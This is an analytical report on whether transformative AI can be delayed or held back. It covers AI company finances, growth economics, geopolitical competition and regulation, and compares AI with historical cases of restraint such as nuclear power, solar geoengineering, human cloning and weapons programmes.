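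OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year. It has also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still not raised the full amount. These figures come from the Financial Times and The Information, as cited in *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale.

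OpenAI has nonetheless committed to spending about $750 billion on computing and infrastructure up to 2030, according to an investment newsletter by Sharp (2026), *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*. At the present rate, its revenue from 2027 to 2030 would total $200 billion. Some of its suppliers are already counting on the money, and Sharp warns that a default could spread through the technology industry.

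Companies don't seem to need high revenue to stay in the race, at least for a while. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, yet they keep developing models. Several can fund this from their other businesses.

### Explosive growth

If AI made the economy much larger, estimates based on today's wages could greatly understate the financial reward for developing it. Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments for and against "explosive growth", in which world output rises by more than 30% a year, doubling in under three years.

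The main argument for it is that AI would remove a limit on growth. A country can reinvest its income in factories, but it can't quickly produce more people to work in them. If AI systems can do people's jobs, the country can buy more workers, use their output to buy more again, and so on. In one of the review's models, technology does not improve at all, and growth still passes 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

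where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that the economy reinvests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated *c* from the computing that a human brain does. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 2023 prices it came to about $15,000, so the economy would have to reinvest 20% of its output, which Western countries have managed in the past. If the brain does ten times as much computing, *c* is $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

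In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even. They took seriously the possibility that shortages of land or energy, or slow construction, could prevent explosive growth, but thought each was unlikely to do so.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote with more confidence in the Mechanize essay, which they wrote with Matthew Barnett. They argue that AI assists people today only because its abilities are limited, and that competition will eventually favour AI that replaces people. Even if a tool does 90% of a job instantly, its user can do at most ten times as much work. An AI that also does the last 10% has no such limit, since its owner can buy more machines. Companies that keep people in the process would then lose business to companies that don't, and countries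 that refuse AI would fall far behind.

The 2023 review contains material for a reply. It considers what happens if AI takes over most tasks but leaves a fraction *f* to people. If the supply of AI labour for the other tasks is practically unlimited, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. A value of −1 is within the range that economists have estimated for machines and labour in the United States. If people still do 10% of tasks, output rises 100-fold. A society could therefore keep people in many jobs and still become enormously richer, which weakens the claim that it would have no choice about automating the rest.

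The figure of 100 is too high for the near future, because the supply of AI labour would be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also found that automating the last remaining tasks raises output the most, because those tasks limit how much all the others can produce. A rival that automated them would gain a further advantage, so competitors would still be tempted to replace people.

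People might also keep some jobs for reasons other than efficiency. A law could require a human to supervise AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and a company might keep a person in charge because it would be liable for the AI's mistakes. If developers can't make AI reliably do what its owners want, using it on a large scale may not be in the owners' interest. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such problems could plausibly prevent explosive growth if 25% of tasks stayed with people and *ρ* were about −2. The formula then gives an eightfold rise in output, which is still a very large gain.

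The argument that AI will replace human workers is convincing as a long-run prediction about unregulated markets. But it doesn't show when this would happen, or that the extra gain from replacing the last human workers would always be enough to overturn a law protecting them.

### Competition between states

Governments want technology partly because they fear one another. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed its adoption when states compete more intensely.

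Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more general theory called military-economic adaptationism. He explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Scholars who study one invention closely usually conclude that people's ideas and decisions shaped it, while those who study whole centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because people have more choice on a small scale than on a large one.

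A community can do what it likes with a new technology for a time. But its way of life needs resources to last and spread, and other communities want the same resources. Sooner or later it may also have to defend itself. If one community gains an advantage from the technology, the others must adopt it or lose ground. Many adopt it before losing anything, because they can foresee the loss. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of aeroplanes.

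His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, they brought the country's gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan kept this policy for about two centuries. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade, promising to come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

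The example supports the theory, but it also shows how long a society can hold out when its circumstances allow. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan was an island, which made it hard to invade. On the steppes of Asia it would have had much less freedom. Dafoe agrees that the pressure varies, and he thinks military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind a rival still influence domestic politics.

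The theory therefore applies most strongly over long periods, among states that can threaten one another, and to technologies that give a real advantage. It also works best when somebody already has the technology, as when the Japanese could see Perry's steamships. No country has transformative AI yet, so the pressure comes from what governments expect their rivals to build. Those expectations could change if governments learned more about one another's programmes. If all the rivals held back, none would gain the advantage that forces the others to follow.

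States may find it harder to forgo AI than to forgo a single weapon. *Engines of Power* suggests that the deepest military changes come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. If AI is like these, a state that kept it out of its economy could not make up for that with a few military systems.

### Laws that change the payoff

Legislators and judges affect how much money companies can make from AI, even when they aren't trying to stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a broad reading of copyright law could keep developers from using much of their training data or selling what they build with it, which would give companies less reason to invest. Strict liability for the damage AI agents do would have a similar effect, as would licensing rules that limited who could sell AI for medical or legal work. The large payoff that makes AI seem inevitable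 depends partly on governments leaving these laws roughly as they are.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless judge it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They argue that the potential gains are large enough to give every government a motive to relax its rules and every company a motive to evade them. AI could also bring overwhelming military advantage, so they expect its regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

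They also argue that limits on training would become harder to enforce as AI took less computing power to train. They think governments could police training runs above about 10²⁷ operations for some time, because such runs need so much equipment. But they cite estimates that algorithms for computer vision doubled in efficiency every 9 or 16 months. After ten years at those rates, a system that had needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 10²³ or 5 × 10²⁴. Governments would have to monitor more and more computers, eventually perhaps everyone's.

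Their historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the industrial revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, workers left illegally and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. Parliament eventually repealed the laws as futile.

These are good reasons to doubt that one country's rules would hold for several decades. But Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether regulation could prevent explosive growth, and they accept that it may delay AI's economic effects. A delay of several years would refute the claim that AI will arrive on a fixed schedule. Their argument about cheaper training also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under the limits, which is doubtful because much of the past improvement depended on growing compute.

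### When investors leave

Investors and governments have given up on AI before, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field, and Britain cut most of its funding for AI research. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also cut back in the 1970s when results fell short of researchers' promises. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Many proved expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

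DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative shows how doubts about feasibility can weaken a military incentive to build AI. The agency began the programme in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. It wanted a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. New managers cut the funding for AI in the late 1980s, while the Cold War was still going on, because they doubted that the approach would work. The programme ended in 1993 without producing the general machine intelligence its founders had hoped for. A machine that could think would have been just as valuable to the military as before, but officials no longer believed that funding the research would produce one soon.

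AI winters slowed the field without ending it. Some researchers carried on with less money, and computers kept getting cheaper because customers outside the field were buying them. But in a new winter, as in a pause, chips would probably improve more slowly.

Disappointing technology is less likely to cause a downturn in AI this time, because AI systems already do a lot of valuable work. The greater danger is that companies run out of money before their revenue catches up with their spending, which is far higher than in the 1980s. So far, investors who have lost confidence in OpenAI have been able to turn to Anthropic, and moving money between labs does little to delay AI. A loss of confidence in the whole industry would matter more, because developers would then have to rely on sales revenue, wealthier owners or government funding.

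### War, pandemic and depression

Events outside the industry could also cut off funding or the supply of chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists five kinds of disruption and estimates the chance that each won't delay transformative AGI past 2043.

| Disruption | Chance of getting through | Main reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments would respond to fears about jobs, safety and security |
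| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | An early and costly AGI might advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | Sanctions after an invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemic | 90% | Better biotechnology makes engineered diseases more likely |
| Severe depression | 95% | A collapse in investment could set development back by years |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about a 38% chance that none of the disruptions delays AI beyond 2043, so by these figures at least one probably would. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied that 38% by their estimates for five technical and industrial steps and reached a forecast of 0.4%. The method is valid only if each number is the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is difficult to judge for ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying so many probabilities nearly always produces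 a small result.

The forecast now looks much too low, mainly because of its estimates for three technical steps. It put the chance of finding the necessary algorithms at 60%, of then getting AI to learn skills faster than people do at 40%, and of running it for less than $25 an hour at 16%, for a combined chance of about 4%. AI has since advanced so quickly that Lifland and colleagues expect it to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027. If we treat the three steps as certain and keep the other estimates, the forecast rises from 0.4% to about 10%. If we also assume cheap robots and enough chips and power, it rises to 38%. However, the forecast set a demanding standard that has not yet been met, requiring AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

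An earlier arrival also leaves less time for something to go wrong. If the risk of disruption were spread evenly over the twenty years to 2043, the chance of avoiding disruption in any five of those years would be about 78%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of war and regulation to rise as AGI came closer, because rival states would fear losing power and workers would fear losing their jobs. If they were right, an earlier arrival would bring those risks forward too.

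Economies can recover quickly from even the worst shocks. Dafoe notes that Germany and Japan returned to their earlier growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. A war or depression is therefore stronger evidence against transformative AI arriving on a fixed schedule than against it arriving eventually. Regulation and war, which both depend on what governments decide, are the two largest risks on the list, with a 49% chance of getting through both.

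## Which technologies were delayed or abandoned despite large incentives?

People have held back from technologies that seemed to be worth billions of dollars a year, and in a few cases trillions. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that somebody could pursue. It is easy to confuse with a loss of interest, so AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies, counts a case only if somebody expected to gain a lot from the technology and held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. A company that gives up a profitable drug trial because volunteers might die would count, but one that cancels a reactor because it would lose money would not.

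### Nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger estimates in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) what the United States loses by building hardly any nuclear reactors. He thinks that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. Switching a fifth of the country's electricity supply from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. But coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so a switch that large would replace nearly all coal power. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing in direct costs and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

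Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but federal regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes when a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Since 1978 American utilities have started building only two reactors that went on to produce power, both at Vogtle in Georgia. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this outcome or regulators had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors.

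Costs turned upwards in other countries too. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) studied seven countries that had built 58% of the world's power reactors. He fitted Wright's law to each country's costs, measuring experience by the total nuclear capacity on which construction had started worldwide. Costs fell until the late 1960s or the 1970s, depending on the country, and then rose.

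| Country | Change in construction cost per doubling of world capacity, before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| India | −7% | +54% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% |
| South Korea | No reactors yet | −33% |

Three doublings would multiply the cost of a reactor by seven at the American rate and by two at the French rate. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government decided to get most of the country's electricity from nuclear power and announced the plan without a debate in parliament. Protests achieved little, and reactors came to supply about 70% of French electricity.

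Italy and Germany closed working reactors. Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident. Germany responded to Fukushima by phasing out nuclear power, and its last reactors closed in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 early deaths a year, while the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year.

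Restraint is a less certain explanation for the American case. Lang calculates that reactors might cost a tenth of what they do now if the early trend had lasted, but he extends a trend from roughly the industry's first fifteen years across the next 45 and does not investigate why it ended. South Korea is the best evidence that costs need not rise, since its reactors cost about a quarter as much to build as American ones. That counts against the idea that nuclear plants inherently get more expensive as people build more of them, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes to a generation of environmentalists. But costs also rose in France, whose government badly wanted reactors. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports that France's newest reactor took 17 years to build and cost about four times its budget, and that Chinese projects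 begun between 2010 and 2020 took about 45% longer than planned. Safety rules probably explain much of the American increase, but bad management and cheaper alternatives contributed to the industry's decline.

The restraint on nuclear power is now weakening. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the lower house of Italy's parliament passed a bill in June 2026 that would help bring reactors back. The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, two of which have contracts to power data centres. According to AP's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), those plants had closed largely because their electricity was too expensive. A permit for a reactor by the company X-energy has also raised hopes, but costs are still high, according to Young's *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (2026).

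Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, and 38 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026). But Green (2026), in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, reports that nuclear power's share of world electricity has halved since 1996, to 8.8%, and that output outside China is 14% below its 2006 level. Quiggin (2026), in *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, found that the pledge had so far led to only one final investment decision, for two British reactors. Green and Quiggin are both sceptical of nuclear power, but their figures suggest that an industry needs much longer to recover from a ban than a government needs to lift it.

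### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most simply by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Heninger's geoengineering study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the direct cost at $1 to 10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 to 10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, mostly from avoiding damage from warming. Side effects, such as less sunlight for solar panels, might cost up to $100 billion a year.

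Whoever paid for the spraying would get very little of that benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global total. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, his colleague Korzekwa (2023) says this uncertainty about who would gain is the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts' cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

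Climate scientists did the most to stop work on cooling the planet with sulphur, at first by writing little about it. A Soviet scientist proposed the idea in 1974, but until 2006 researchers published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an article on it, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

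Outdoor experiments have been harder to start. British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a tethered balloon in 2012. A Harvard team wanted to release a small amount of particles in the stratosphere. It called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and abandoned the project in 2024. Funding is also scarce because most climate scientists oppose the experiments and government funders tend to follow their advice. The opposition partly sustains itself, because opponents of testing cite the lack of evidence that the method is safe, and governments won't use a method that nobody has tested outdoors.

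Governments also have an ordinary reason to wait, because the particles would start cooling the planet within months. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has used them while the damage from warming is still fairly low. He finds the lack of research harder to explain.

Private companies have moved faster than governments. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, in amounts far too small to affect the climate, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles and a way to spread them. Scientists still disagree about the idea. More than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and could be dangerous, but *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that opinion is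 beginning to shift as climate forecasts get worse. No country has tried it, more than fifty years after it was first proposed.

### Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which takes fewer people and can take much less time than waiting for them to catch the disease. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have got COVID-19 vaccines licensed one to eight months sooner. Each month gained would have saved at least 720,000 years of life. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using challenge trials lost 100,000 to a million lives and $1 to 10 trillion.

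No law forbade these trials, but researchers who experiment on people need an ethics committee's approval, and drug companies need regulators to accept their results. A 1974 law gave American ethics committees their present role, after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa explains that such bodies lean towards refusal because people blame them if they approve a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames them for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Opponents also had a substantive objection in 2020, that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill.

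British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. None of the volunteers had major health problems six months later, though some had a weakened sense of smell. Even then, the researchers were studying how the infection develops, not testing a vaccine.

The estimate of eight months is probably too high. Researchers would first have had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, and results from healthy young adults might not have applied to the old people most at risk. The conventional trials were also quick, because the virus was spreading so fast that many participants were soon exposed to it. Pfizer and Moderna also had little to gain from an earlier licence, since demand for their vaccines would still have existed two months later.

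Challenge trials have become standard for testing vaccines against some diseases, such as malaria and dengue, and researchers could not have developed the R21 malaria vaccine without them, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. But they are still rare. The trade publication PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious disease studies.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives vaccines against strep A as an example of a long medical delay. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

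### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. A country might hope to gain an advantage over its rivals by cloning its most gifted people, and some grieving or infertile parents would have paid for a cloned child. Governments acted before anyone could try human cloning. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, dozens of other countries passed similar laws, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

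No one has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. Enough effort could probably overcome the technical obstacles, since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Grace finds it notable that so many countries have held back without an explicit agreement. But the incentive to clone people was weak. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a government would have had to wait at least twenty years for its clones to do anything useful. Most parents had other ways to have children.

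Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that descendants can inherit. It might one day prevent genetic diseases or enhance healthy children. For now it offers less, because most couples who risk passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

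Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned the experiment. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, by which time a third edited child had been born. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop regulators from considering applications for such trials. These measures appear to have discouraged imitators, at least in public. Commercial interest has since returned, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe.

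### Nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons can protect a state from invasion and give a small state influence over a large one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

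Countries abandoned their nuclear weapons programs for different reasons. Sweden worked on a bomb for about two decades and gave up in the late 1960s, when its military preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. The United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to press them to stop. Argentina and Brazil, which had feared each other, opened their nuclear plants to mutual inspection in 1991. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It dismantled six around 1990, as the war on its borders ended and white rule neared its end.

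The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made it easier for governments to keep to these decisions, because inspectors could reassure each country about its neighbours. Most of these decisions have lasted more than thirty years. Few would pass AI Impacts' test, however, because governments gave up the bomb mainly for their own sake: it would have cost too much, angered an ally or provoked a rival. These cases are better evidence that outsiders can change a government's incentives than that governments will give up an advantage out of concern for others.

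### Maas's survey of delayed and abandoned projects

Maas has compiled a much longer working list of about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. In *Paths Untaken*, he gives six causes for the longest delays.

| Cause of the delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers worked for about 5,000 years before the flying shuttle of 1733 |
| Investors misunderstood the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
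| Local culture | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government policy | Japan's shoguns suppressed firearms |
| Political infighting | Rivalries delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles |
| Earlier choices drew money elsewhere | Neural networks lost out to other approaches to AI |

Of the six delays, only the shoguns' policy was restraint, and it also kept weapons away from anyone who might have overthrown them. In the other five cases, nobody decided that the technology was too dangerous. Some of the explanations for the delays are also doubtful. For example, the heavy batteries and short range of early electric cars probably put off more buyers than their image did.

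The sawmills are perhaps the most interesting of the six cases, because the fear of losing money to a ban that did not exist was enough to keep investors away.

Maas's second group consists of projects that governments planned or began and then dropped. Their causes are just as mixed.

| Project | Why it probably ended | Concern about harm? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud seeding to flood supply routes in the Vietnam War | Newspapers exposed it, and a treaty of 1977 banned such methods | Yes |
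| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima | No military target called for anything so large | Partly |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Shielding for the crew was too heavy, a crash could spread radiation, and missiles could do the same job | Partly |
| Radiological "death dust" | Nuclear and chemical weapons were more useful | Little |
| Half a billion copper needles in orbit, to reflect radio signals | Satellites did the job better | Little |
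| OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network | Ministries fought over who would control it | No |
| French hovertrains | Officials had interests in a competing project | No |

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is also on Maas's list, but its managers cut it because they doubted it would work. Of the seven projects in the table, cloud seeding is the only one that a government gave up mainly because people thought it was wrong, though its military benefit was also uncertain. Maas acknowledges that it is hard to establish why a project ended. He argues that treaties, public pressure and fear of harm mattered in a few cases, and so poor technical prospects are not the only thing that stops a technology.

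### Restraint that failed

The most important failure of restraint is nuclear weapons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, so that Germany could not use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. By the middle of 1940 American journals were holding back papers on fission, but every major country already knew the basic facts. Szilard wanted only to hinder Germany, and he urged the US government to build the bomb first.

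After the Second World War the United States proposed that an international agency own all dangerous nuclear plants, and offered to give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. That October a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. President Truman overruled them within three months, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one. The United States tested its hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955. The scientists who objected delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few months at most, even though they included many of the people best able to build it.

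Biological weapons show how a treaty can fail in secret. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an international treaty banning them. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The programme continued until after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who could have found it sooner. Korzekwa calls it the best example he can think of in which a government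 secretly did something most people consider unethical.

From 1718, Britain passed laws against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to protect its industry, an example Erdil and Besiroglu cite. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789. By the end of 1790, machines he had built largely from memory were spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had patented the design in 1769, so the laws kept it out of America for about twenty years at most. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

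American limits on encryption ended much sooner. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days. Phil Zimmermann released a free strong encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters published the program's code as a printed book, since the export rules did not cover books.

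The government dropped most of the limits in 2000, but for several years before that, they had left most foreigners using web browsers with weak encryption.

The laws on machinery and encryption were weaker in one respect than the bans on cloning, because in each case a single country was trying to stop foreigners from getting something it still used itself. Foreigners had a strong incentive to get around these laws and no reason to pass similar ones. Most people subject to cloning bans agree with them, and a scientist who moves abroad to escape one is likely to find another there.

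### Missing cases and false ones

A list of examples can't show how often restraint succeeds. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts set out to count the tempting technologies that people built. Merton's list of multiple discoveries had a similar gap.

The lists also leave out many real cases. A proposal that officials rejected is less widely recorded than a weapon that somebody built, and may survive only in a secret file. Some decisions left no document because a researcher foresaw the consequences of an idea and chose another subject. Maas adds that people misread even the cases they know about. When a state gives up a promising technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

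But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count failed projects as restraint. Many expensive projects have ended, and officials have good reason to describe a failure as a wise decision. Suppose people held back from 20 valuable technologies that would have worked, and half of those decisions left no public record. A historian who found the other ten and added 30 projects that would have failed anyway would have a list of 40, which is twice the true number and still leaves out half of the real cases.

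Slow progress can also be mistaken for deliberate restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If the delay had lasted until the 1970s, a historian might have concluded that penicillin did not work or that doctors had thought it too dangerous.

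Lists of delayed or abandoned technologies also go out of date. In 2023 AI Impacts counted Belgium among the countries phasing out nuclear power and Italy among those that had rejected it for decades, but both are now changing those policies. Someone making a list today can't tell a permanent decision from a long delay, and most of the cases AI Impacts studied are less than sixty years old.

The most reliable way to tell whether a technology was abandoned out of restraint or because it had poor prospects is to see whether anyone else went ahead with it. France ran on nuclear power while Italy shut its plants, and nine countries have nuclear weapons, which Sweden decided to do without. He Jiankui's patients gave birth to gene-edited children, though doctors still don't know whether the editing harmed the children or protects them from HIV. Solar geoengineering is harder to judge because nobody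 has tried it. The best evidence that it could work comes from volcanoes. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two.

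## Do those cases show that AI could be held back?

People held back from reactors, cloning and geoengineering under particular conditions, and some of those don't apply to AI. The table compares AI with the earlier cases on seven features that affect how well restraint holds.

| Feature | Where restraint lasted | AI in late 2026 | Restraint on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Coal and gas could replace nuclear power | Nothing else could do most human work | Harder |
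| Speed of payoff | Clones would take 20 years to grow up | Developers can sell a new model within a year | Harder |
| Who gets the gain | Mostly the public, for geoengineering and faster vaccine trials | Developers and their governments expect a large share | Harder |
| Visibility | Regulators can see a reactor long before it runs | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify | Somewhat harder |
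| Capable actors | Many countries could afford geoengineering | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Easier, for now |
| Professional norms | Most climate scientists opposed outdoor experiments | Many researchers want a joint slowdown but keep working | Harder, but changing |
| Effect of one breach | One gene-editing scientist did little damage to the ban | One uncontrolled system might cause a global disaster | Much harder |

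These verdicts are rough, and there are too few cases to work out how much each feature matters.

### Substitutes and quick payoffs

Matthew Barnett and colleagues object that the best-known cases of restraint are weak evidence that AI could be held back. They argue that a technology is easy to restrict when an alternative works about as well and costs about the same. A country without nuclear power can still burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. Cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a real competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

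They think a fair test needs a technology whose advantages are quick, overwhelming and impossible to get any other way. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to stop them. Another example is the printing press, which Catholic monarchies tried to control through licensing and censorship without stopping the growth of Protestantism. They also cite Britain's laws on machinery and American limits on encryption. They conclude that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but not forgo it.

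The objection is right about nuclear power and cloning, and AI pays off much sooner. A reader commenting on the blog post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Politicians would therefore find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and estimated its potential market at $30 trillion.

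Still, the incentive to clone people looks weaker now than it did at the time. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine routinely presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that fear of clones was a form of racism. Predictions that AI is inevitable could turn out equally wrong, although AI already has paying customers, which human cloning never had.

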